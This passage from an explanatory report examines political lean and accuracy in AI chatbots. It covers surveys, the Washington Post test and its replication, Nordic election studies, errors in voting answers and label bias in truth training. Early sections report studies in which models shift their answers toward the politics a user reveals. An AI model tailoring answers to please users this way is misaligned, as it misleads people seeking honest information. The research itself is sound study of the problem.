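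Next they repeated both quizzes and the 500 most divisive survey questions under six conditions. In one, they again gave no information about the asker. In the other five, they put a sentence about the asker before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total. The table shows how often the models' answers to the 500 survey questions were closer to those of Democrats.

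| Who is asking | Closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| University researcher studying AI | Within 5 points of the figure above for each model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, all six models gave answers closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most, staying closer to Democrats on only 14 to 15% of questions. GPT-5's Political Compass score moved from −1.07 to +0.47, and every model except GPT-4o crossed into the right half. Introducing the asker as a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also moved the answers to the right, though less. Introducing the asker as a researcher from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, made little difference.

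On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the average change in distance to the asker's own party, models shifted eight times as far towards conservatives as towards progressives. Much of this difference is a *ceiling effect*, in which a score near one end of its scale has little room to move further in that direction, so the ratio overstates how much more readily models shift towards conservatives. Before the asker was introduced, only 23 to 30% of answers could still move towards the progressive side, and a progressive asker moved 10 to 17 percentage points. For a conservative asker, 70 to 77% could move, and 28 to 62 points did. As a share of the available room, the two shifts are much more alike.

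The ceiling is even lower when the measure is distance. In the three-option example above, the model that always picks the first option is 0.25 away from Democrats, and no other single option would bring it closer. Each model in the main experiment gave one answer per question, so if it had already picked the typical Democratic answer, it couldn't get any closer to Democrats, whoever was asking.

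### Sycophancy or a fixed lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel don't deny that the models lean left by default, but they argue that the default answer is itself partly sycophantic, because a bare survey question suggests a particular kind of asker. When they had the models describe who was probably asking, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. In another experiment, they used 30 very divisive questions and asked the models what answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no information about the asker, the models named the more Democratic answer 75% of the time. The share rose only to 87% when the asker was progressive, and fell to 19% when the asker was conservative.

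These results fit their explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct will probably predict that a researcher wants to hear it, since researchers presumably want correct answers. The lean would then cause the prediction rather than result from it. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to place the unknown asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint. It should be lower if the models were adapting to an imagined left-wing academic.

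"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could also take it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly plays some part. They reply that the models that leaned furthest left at the start also shifted right the most (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models with firm left-wing commitments should have moved less. This isn't very strong evidence, because it comes from six models, and the ones that start furthest left would move the most if they all ended up imitating the same sort of conservative.

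Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, avoided some of this ambiguity. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items and placed a profile of the user in the background instructions, separate from the request. In other versions, the user gave no profile but argued for one side. Some models responded more to the profile, and others more to the argument. When a user supplied both, the answer generally moved by less than the sum of the two separate effects. A model trained not to agree with stated opinions may therefore still infer users' opinions from their backgrounds.

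The best evidence that some of the lean comes from the model itself is a small experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel. They described the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey", a retiree or a student doing homework. On the 30 divisive questions, the first two descriptions moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032 on the distance scale, and the student description made almost no difference. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. So the lean barely changes for people who reveal nothing about their politics, and disappears for those who say they are conservative.

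### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. Its reporters put political questions to several chatbots and checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. They required answers of no more than 30 words, written at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers and both sides in 16.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

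According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. xAI's Grok 4.3, which Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-only answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

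A later study repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the unusual conditions one after another. The share of left-only answers fell at every step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
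| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit matters because two arguments take more space than one. The other instructions also mattered, but it is less clear why. One of them told the model not to give "the essay" a title. Further trials suggested that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, although the difference was within the margin of error. It is worrying that such a trivial instruction might affect a result that made national news.

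The last step removed questions that don't really divide the parties. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post scored "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans wouldn't give it, so a model that answers "no" isn't siding with Democrats. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On these questions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time, and Claude always did.

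Some of the remaining questions had loaded wording. One set government control of college classes against "academic freedom", and few conservatives would describe their position that way. Some of the answers that gave both sides may also be false balance, because a question can be settled even when many people disagree about it. Claude's perfect score therefore doesn't prove that its answers were accurate.

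The Post's test still has some value. Few people set a 30-word limit, but voice assistants and search summaries often give very short answers. An unbiased model with room for only one argument should pick the left-leaning one about as often as the right-leaning one, but GPT-5.5 almost always picked the left-leaning one.

An answer can mention both sides but give the right-leaning argument only half a sentence before explaining why it fails, so the replication scored the answers again under stricter criteria, using the fairest version of the test. On the first criterion, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments, and 21.1% didn't present the right-leaning ones in any substantive way. For Claude, 29.5% showed a leftward preference, but all of those gave serious consideration to the other side.

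The second criterion was the overall leaning of each answer, including its choice of evidence, hedges and conclusion. This was meant to avoid penalising a model for the loaded wording of a question. By this measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least slightly left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left. These results are much milder than the Post's, but they still show some lean to the left.

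The new scores came from two other AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the same companies as the models being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases, and a human check of small samples found almost no disagreements. But most of those checks were about whether an answer gave one side or both, which is easier to judge than a slight preference. Hall warned in 2025 that AI models could not yet accurately predict how slanted an answer would seem to readers.

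### Elections in Sweden and Denmark

"Left of centre" means something different in a country where most parties support public healthcare. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before the September 2026 election. They took most of their 107 policy proposals from online guides that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media post, and phrased each request in three ways: neutral, favourable and unfavourable. This gave 148,302 responses, which an AI classifier sorted by how strongly each supported or opposed the proposal. The team hasn't yet finished checking the classifier against human judgement.

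With neutral requests, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, which probably has more to do with the wording of the requests than with politics. A "neutral" request might ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case in favour. The five models other than Grok tended to support both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed.

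Grok was the exception, and the wording can't explain why. It leaned against a third legal gender and almost always supported the repeal, so it took the conservative position on both. The largest gap between the models was over whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants. On a scale from −2 to +2, Grok averaged +1.22 and the other models almost exactly zero. Grok was also much more favourable than the others to banning burqas in public, imprisoning children and deporting people for minor offences.

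Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, were numerically closest to all six models, though the conservative Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

The closeness to the Social Democrats may not mean much, because the scale places a balanced model closest to whichever party has the mildest positions, left-wing or right-wing. Party positions are −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scores 0 on every issue is one or two points away from every party on each one. GPT, which produced many balanced texts, is fairly close to this case. An average can also hide large disagreements. For example, the Social Democrats strongly oppose a third legal gender, which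 most of the models tended to support.

The Swedish results differ from those of an earlier American study cited by Bruinsma and colleagues. That study used the same kinds of writing task, and every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The models might write differently in Swedish, or similar views might be closer to the political center in Sweden. Regular users might also get different results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) notes that the team tested single requests, whereas a chatbot may take a regular user's history into account.

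Danish researchers led by Stephanie Brandl tested AI models in February and March 2026 with a Danish voting guide and a more practical task. The University of Copenhagen's news release *Researchers* reports that all the models were at or to the left of the centre when they answered the guide's questions. The team also built fictitious voters from the answers of real candidates and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all on the right, as a first choice.

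The quiz placed the models slightly left of centre, but they favoured a party well to their right as well as parties near them, which the quiz alone couldn't have predicted. Brandl suggests that the models may have little information about Danish politics, since most of their sources are in English. If so, some of the skew comes from a lack of information rather than a political preference, though either can lead to the wrong recommendation for a Venstre supporter.

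### What holds up across the tests

Models rank differently from test to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced in the Post's test, but it came last of five in a benchmark by the company Vetto, which tested whether models stay neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages. It passed 30% of the time, compared with 72% for Grok 4.3, the model that stood out in Sweden for its conservative answers. A model can give both sides in a single reply and still yield to a user who keeps pushing. eWeek reports that models as different as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 scored between 94 and 97% on Anthropic's own test, which compares how well models handle matching requests from the left and the right.

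A model's lean can also change with new versions. Readers in the 2025 study rated xAI's models the most left-leaning after OpenAI's, which the Swedish results alone would not have suggested. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington.

The size of the lean also varies with the test. It shrinks when the model has more space to answer, when the questions actually divide the parties, and when the lean is measured by Swedish rather than American standards. It can reverse when users say they are conservative.

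Quizzes, survey comparisons, readers' ratings and the Post's questions all show a left lean by American standards, and for GPT-5.5 it remains after the replication's corrections. In Scandinavia the models are at the centre or somewhat left of it. No test puts the mainstream models as a group to the right of centre when they know nothing about the person asking. But none of these tests measures whether the left-leaning answers are less accurate than the alternatives, so a consistent lean is not yet evidence of curator bias.

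## How accurate are AI answers about politics, and do the errors favour one side?

Chatbots answer most factual questions about politics correctly. In tests from 2026, the share of answers with a factual error ranged from zero to about half, depending on the model, the questions and who graded the answers. The mistakes are mainly outdated facts, invented facts, facts from the wrong source, and false assumptions that the model accepts from the question. It is much less clear whether these mistakes favour one political side.

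### Outdated voting rules

Voting rules suit an accuracy test because they have official answers, but they are difficult for chatbots because they differ between states and keep changing. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten American states. Its researchers had written complete answers beforehand from official sources. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 got 89% fully right and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models got 61 to 66%.

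In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file used to have five business days after the election to fix the problem, but for the 2026 elections they had five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old rule. Someone who followed their advice after the election on Tuesday 3 November could have turned up on 10 November, two days too late. The institute chose its states partly because their rules had changed recently, so the models would probably do better across the whole country.

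A much larger test covered 63 close races in the 2026 midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and the consultancy Dewey Digital collected and assessed answers from seven AI products, using questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

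McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, which lets programmers reach a model without the Claude website, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, the testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers from the interface and the website and found them similar, but this comparison was internal, so the reply is hard to assess. The objection also applies to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, which used developer interfaces for five of its six models. But GPT-5.5 was one of the five and still came first, so using a developer interface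 doesn't by itself make a model inaccurate.

The most encouraging result comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which checked answers against official state sources. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of responses from Google's AI search and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. But during this second round, Google had begun to replace its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. The error rate also doesn't count omissions. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers.

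### Invented details and wrong sources

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on a wider range of news topics and published the results in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of the 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. On election questions, the error rate was nearly 36% overall and nearly 52% for Grok, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The study's most quoted figure, that 90% of election answers failed, counts slanted answers and poor sources as well as factual errors.

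AI judges graded the responses. Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. They disagreed with the experts in the other 14% of cases, which is more often than they found an error in ChatGPT's answers (9%), so that error rate could easily be too high or too low. The judges' mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap between ChatGPT and Grok, but part of it could come from length, because a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

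Some errors look like inventions. Gemini gave the premium increase for certain health insurance plans in Arkansas as 65 to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Others look more like mix-ups. Claude credited two quotes to the congressman Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a model has made up a figure or misread one.

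In another audit, most errors came from failed searches and the wrong sources. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News stories, treating what the BBC had reported as the correct answer. The three best chatbots scored between 93 and 96%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

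The questions came from six of the BBC's regional services. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. The models could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned an English page on the same subject instead of the Hindi story. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English industry website that put the share at 10 to 12% and answered 10%. This counted as an error because it didn't match the BBC, although the website may have been right.

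Across all six services, 38.8% of the errors occurred because the model found nothing relevant enough, and 32.7% because it relied on a related page with different facts. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its responses. A test based on BBC stories therefore disadvantages models whose developers comply with the BBC's wishes.

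Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search tool Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. These figures are more than a year old, and the journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience.

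Chatbots can give wrong answers despite having good sources, and correct answers with bad ones. In Forum AI's test, Claude had the best sources on average but nearly the highest error rate. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026) reports a test by the research group Just Facts in which four chatbots answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but only 46% of the sources they gave existed and were valid. Of the 419 sources, 86 were web addresses that had apparently never existed.

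### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the events they ask about. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of questions about American and Canadian news, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Models that noticed a mistake did not always correct it. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time. Grok flagged only 59%, but its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway.

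Models do much better with well-known political falsehoods. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections in each state. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and supported it in only 4 of 300. An AI model graded these answers, and people checked 5% of them. But in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used only ten claims, which it had chosen and judged false itself.

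The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested did best on specific allegations of past fraud, which journalists have debunked many times. Five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's completed ballots) in North Carolina. Many of the claims, such as those about noncitizens voting, are more popular on the right than on the left, so we can't tell from these results whether the models would be as firm with false claims that are popular on the left.

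### Do the mistakes help one side?

Errors that favoured one side would be a clearer sign of bias than a lean in opinions. A model's support for a $15 minimum wage may reflect a correct reading of the evidence and values that many people share, but neither evidence nor values can justify a factual error. If the questions are equally hard, an unbiased model's mistakes should help each side about equally often. When most of a chatbot's mistakes help one party, something other than the evidence is probably affecting its answers, though the cause could be its training text rather than anything its developers chose.

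Many errors, such as a wrong registration deadline, don't help either side's arguments. A wrong deadline can still lose a party votes if its supporters get more wrong answers than their opponents do. The models tested by de la Fuente and colleagues gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish. That gap is unfair to Spanish speakers of any party, but it isn't evidence that the models' answers favour one party's version of the facts.

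There is little evidence on whether errors favour one party's version of the facts. In the most direct test, Just Facts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 100 multiple-choice questions. It designed some to draw out falsehoods common on the left, such as the claim that government funding per college student has fallen since 2000. Others targeted falsehoods common on the right, such as the claim that the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country. The published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 questions targeted left-wing falsehoods and 33 targeted right-wing ones.

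| Chatbot | Wrong on left-wing falsehoods (of 67) | Wrong on right-wing falsehoods (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 (25%) | 2 (6%) |
| Gemini | 16 (24%) | 3 (9%) |
| Claude | 13 (19%) | 3 (9%) |
| Grok | 11 (16%) | 9 (27%) |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. Just Facts wrote both the questions and the answers, and the left-wing questions may have been harder. In the college example, the correct answer depends on counting federal as well as state and local money. The question's wording makes that reasonably clear, but a model whose training text on the subject was mostly about state budget cuts could easily get it wrong.

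However, differences in difficulty can't explain everything. All four chatbots answered the same questions, so if the ones about left-wing falsehoods were just harder, Grok should have done worse on them too. Instead, it made fewer mistakes than ChatGPT on those questions and many more on the ones about right-wing falsehoods. This suggests that the two models' errors tilt in different directions relative to each other, although the numbers are small. We can't tell which model is closer to neutral without knowing how hard the two sets of questions were.

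Forum AI found a similar contrast in slant. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini failed its neutrality check, they mostly leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. But its account doesn't give the direction of the factual errors. In one of its examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made mistakes about childcare costs that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, which would suit people who want more public spending on childcare. A single example can't establish a pattern, though, and Forum AI could have picked others.

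### AI fact-checks on X

Users of the social network X can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1,671,841 such requests from February to September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is not known for favouring Democrats, so this is unlikely to be a bias that xAI intended.

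A fact-checker that rates more Republican than Democratic posts as false may not be biased. Suppose that 40 of 100 Republican posts and 20 of 100 Democratic posts are false, and that a fact-checker misjudges 10% of true posts and 10% of false ones from each party. It will rate 42 Republican posts as false (36 correctly and 6 wrongly) and 26 Democratic ones (18 correctly and 8 wrongly). Now suppose that a biased checker also catches 90% of false posts from each party, but wrongly rejects 20% of true Republican posts and only 5% of true Democratic ones. It will rate 48 Republican posts and 22 Democratic ones as false. Those totals alone don't show which checker is biased. To find out, one needs to know how often each checker rejects true posts and accepts false ones from each party.

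The posts in the study weren't a random sample, because users of both parties were more likely to request checks of Republican posts. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so a disagreement with one of them doesn't prove the chatbot made a mistake.

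DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, used a larger set of human verdicts, testing 15 models on more than 6,000 claims checked by the American site PolitiFact. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1 when the researchers supplied selected evidence, compared with 0.27 without it. When the models searched the web themselves, nearly all their sources were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned left. This lean could produce more errors in one direction, though a left-leaning source can still be right about a particular claim.

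Comparing the models' errors on Republican and Democratic claims in this collection would be more informative than comparing their sources. But PolitiFact's verdicts are *truth labels*, judgments of true or false that a curator attaches to claims and a test treats as correct. If PolitiFact were harder on one party than the evidence justified, a model that copied its verdicts would appear to make no errors, and a fairer model would look biased.

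## Does training a model to be truthful remove bias or pass it on?

Training a model to be truthful can both remove bias and pass it on. The model learns to reject falsehoods, including those that help one political side. But it also learns any bias in the labels that mark statements as true or false, and it may pick up a political lean from facts that have nothing to do with politics.

### How mostly correct labels pass on a bias

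Suppose two political sides, A and B, each make many factual claims, and 60% of each side's claims are true. Curators label all the claims. They are generous to side A, marking 95% of its true claims and 15% of its false ones as true. They are stricter with side B, for which the figures are 80% and 5%.

| Per 100 claims | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims marked true | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
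| False claims marked true | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| All claims marked true | 63 | 50 |
| Correct labels | 91 | 86 |

A model that learns these labels perfectly will accept 63% of A's claims and 50% of B's, although the two sides are equally truthful. The labels are still correct for 88.5% of claims. A model that started out guessing would therefore become much more accurate and acquire a 13-point slant from the same training.

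Collecting more labels doesn't close the gap. For either side,

share marked true = t × h + (1 − t) × f

where t is the share of claims that are true, h is the share of true claims that curators mark true, and f is the share of false claims that they mark true. The number of claims doesn't appear in the formula. With 100 labelled claims per side, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 7 points, and with 10,000 by about 0.7. More data only makes the estimate settle more firmly on 13. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes a similar point about models that learn from another model's predictions, which can inherit its persistent errors "even with abundant data".

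However, as with the fact-checks on X, the gap alone doesn't prove bias. If 63% of A's claims and 50% of B's were true, and the labels were perfect, the model would correctly accept the same shares.

This makes it risky for a developer to correct for bias by forcing the model to accept the same share of claims from both sides, say, 63%. If the curators were biased, this might restore the 12 true claims per 100 that they wrongly rejected from side B, but if the labels were perfect, it would make the model accept 13 false ones. To find out which case applies, someone has to recheck individual claims independently of the first curators. This example doesn't show whether real fact-checkers err unevenly.

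Imperfect learning can make the slant worse. In the example, which side made a claim is unrelated to whether it is true, but it helps to predict the label. A model that can recognise A's vocabulary but can't judge the claims will predict the labels best by accepting all of A's claims, which raises the 63% to 100%. *From Constitutions to Control* cites earlier statistical work showing more generally that when labels are biased, information that improves predictions of the label can worsen predictions of the truth.

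The same paper tests the transfer directly, but with gender bias rather than political bias. In the experiment, some preference labels for job recommendations were flipped to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models trained on these labels learned the bias, and a chatbot trained on examples selected with those models recommended more stereotyped jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which weren't part of the training. There is no obvious reason why political bias in the labels would behave differently, although the experiment doesn't show that it would spread as far.

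### A left lean from non-political facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether a developer can avoid political bias by training a model on facts that nobody disputes. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they report that the models usually leaned left anyway, which suggests that biased labels are not the only problem.

They trained reward models on pairs of true and false statements from four datasets, so that the models would give the true statement a higher score:

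- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
- FEVER has claims about people and things, drawn from Wikipedia.
- SciQ has school science questions.
- The fourth dataset has 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini, for example that the British Museum is in London or that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

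The reward models started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. None had previously been trained on human preferences. Four datasets and three sizes gave 12 combinations, and the team trained each one five times on different splits of the data.

To measure political lean, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement said the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning statement said employers should decide. A reward model with no political lean should give the two sides the same average score. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

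The most obvious explanation is that the "facts" included some political content. The team searched for political keywords, checked the matches by hand and removed the political examples before training. These made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. Few took a side, although one science question attributed recent global warming to human actions.

Another possibility is that false statements and right-leaning statements share wording habits, such as more frequent use of "not". To check this, the team trained a much simpler program that counts sequences of one to three words. If wording explained the lean, this program should have leaned the same way as the reward models. It did so only on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

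That doesn't rule out style altogether. Many of FEVER's falsehoods have a negative tone, such as the claim that the sprinter Usain Bolt is "incapable of competing in sports". Some of the right-leaning statements are negative too, including claims that subsidies "distort the market" and that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". A language model can detect this similarity in tone even though a program that counts words can't.

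The lean also varied by topic. The figures below combine the general lean from the team's statistical analysis with each topic's additional effect.

| Topic | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.23 towards the left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.12 towards the left |
| Renewable energy | 0.11 towards the left |
| Immigration | 0.10 towards the left |
| Climate change | 0.07 towards the left |
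| Taxation | 0.03 towards the right |
| Death penalty | 0.15 towards the right |

Scores on education, healthcare and higher education also leaned slightly right, by about 0.02 or less. These differences are modest. If the scores follow the usual formula for reward models, a difference of 0.23 means choosing the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time. But always training on the highest-scoring answer could enlarge that preference, as with the raters' 60–40 preference in the wage example.

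### Did the truth training cause the lean?

MIT News' *Study* quotes Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, as saying the team was "actually quite surprised" by the result. The experiment doesn't settle what caused the lean, though, because the team didn't also train the same models on the same pairs with the true and false labels swapped, as a control. If learning to prefer truth causes a left lean, learning to prefer falsehood should cause a right lean. If both versions leaned left, the cause would have to be something the models had learned earlier.

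The political statements are also a problem because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sides and may have written more natural or more persuasive arguments for one of them. In a check with another language model, the left-leaning statements were easier to recognise as liberal than the right-leaning ones were as conservative. The statements in some pairs may also differ in truth. One pair contrasts the claim that investing in clean energy "will create jobs" with the claim that clean-energy subsidies "waste taxpayer money". Both claims mix factual predictions with values, and the evidence might support one more than the other, in which case preferring it wouldn't be bias.

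The models were also tiny by current standards, and a trend across three sizes is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

No one seems to have published a replication of the full experiment. The closest follow-up is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The researchers trained reward models with identical data and settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original pretrained models.

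In this case more data helped, narrowing the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions until it had mostly disappeared at about 100,000 human preferences. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many, and a pair that another team trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. More data can therefore weaken a bias left over from pretraining, because the new examples don't contain it, but not a bias in the labels, which every new batch repeats.

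These experiments measured personal values rather than left-right political views, but they suggest that the Fulay result arose because Pythia already had a political lean, which training on a few thousand facts about rivers and museums would do little to remove.

### Five explanations for the left lean

Researchers have offered several explanations for why so many models lean left, and more than one may be correct. They make different predictions:

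| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models defer to expert consensus | The lean follows the experts, so it should be strong on climate change and reverse on questions such as rent control, which most economists oppose |
| Models learn associations from text | The lean exists before fine-tuning and changes when the text changes |
| A helpful, caring persona has left-wing traits | Training a model's manner moves its politics, even without political examples |
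| Raters prefer left-leaning answers | The lean grows with preference training and depends on who the raters are |
| One side's claims have better support on some topics | The lean disappears when statements are equally well supported or express only values |

Deference to experts doesn't explain the Fulay results very well. The truth-trained models showed less political lean on climate change, where scientists largely agree, than on labour unions or LGBTQ+ rights, where much of the dispute is about values. Fulay and colleagues did find a very strong lean on climate in three existing reward models trained on human preferences, but that lean could come from the raters' own views as easily as from deference to experts.

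Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, combines deference to experts with the persona explanation and argues that a harmless and honest AI system must lean left. According to Hagendorff, honesty requires a model to contradict claims such as climate denial, which are more common on the far right. Hagendorff associates harmlessness with care and fairness, which liberals emphasise, rather than loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. The paper concludes that calling the resulting lean a "bias" is a mistake.

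The argument could well explain part of the lean, but "must" is too strong. Hagendorff counts lower military spending and more redistribution among the better outcomes of left-wing government, but the two sides disagree about whether these outcomes are better. A conservative could reply that a weak military invites wars, which are very harmful. Hagendorff also cites the Fulay experiment as evidence that truthfulness pushes models left, probably through scientific consensus, although the lean on climate was fairly small and the lean on the death penalty was to the right.

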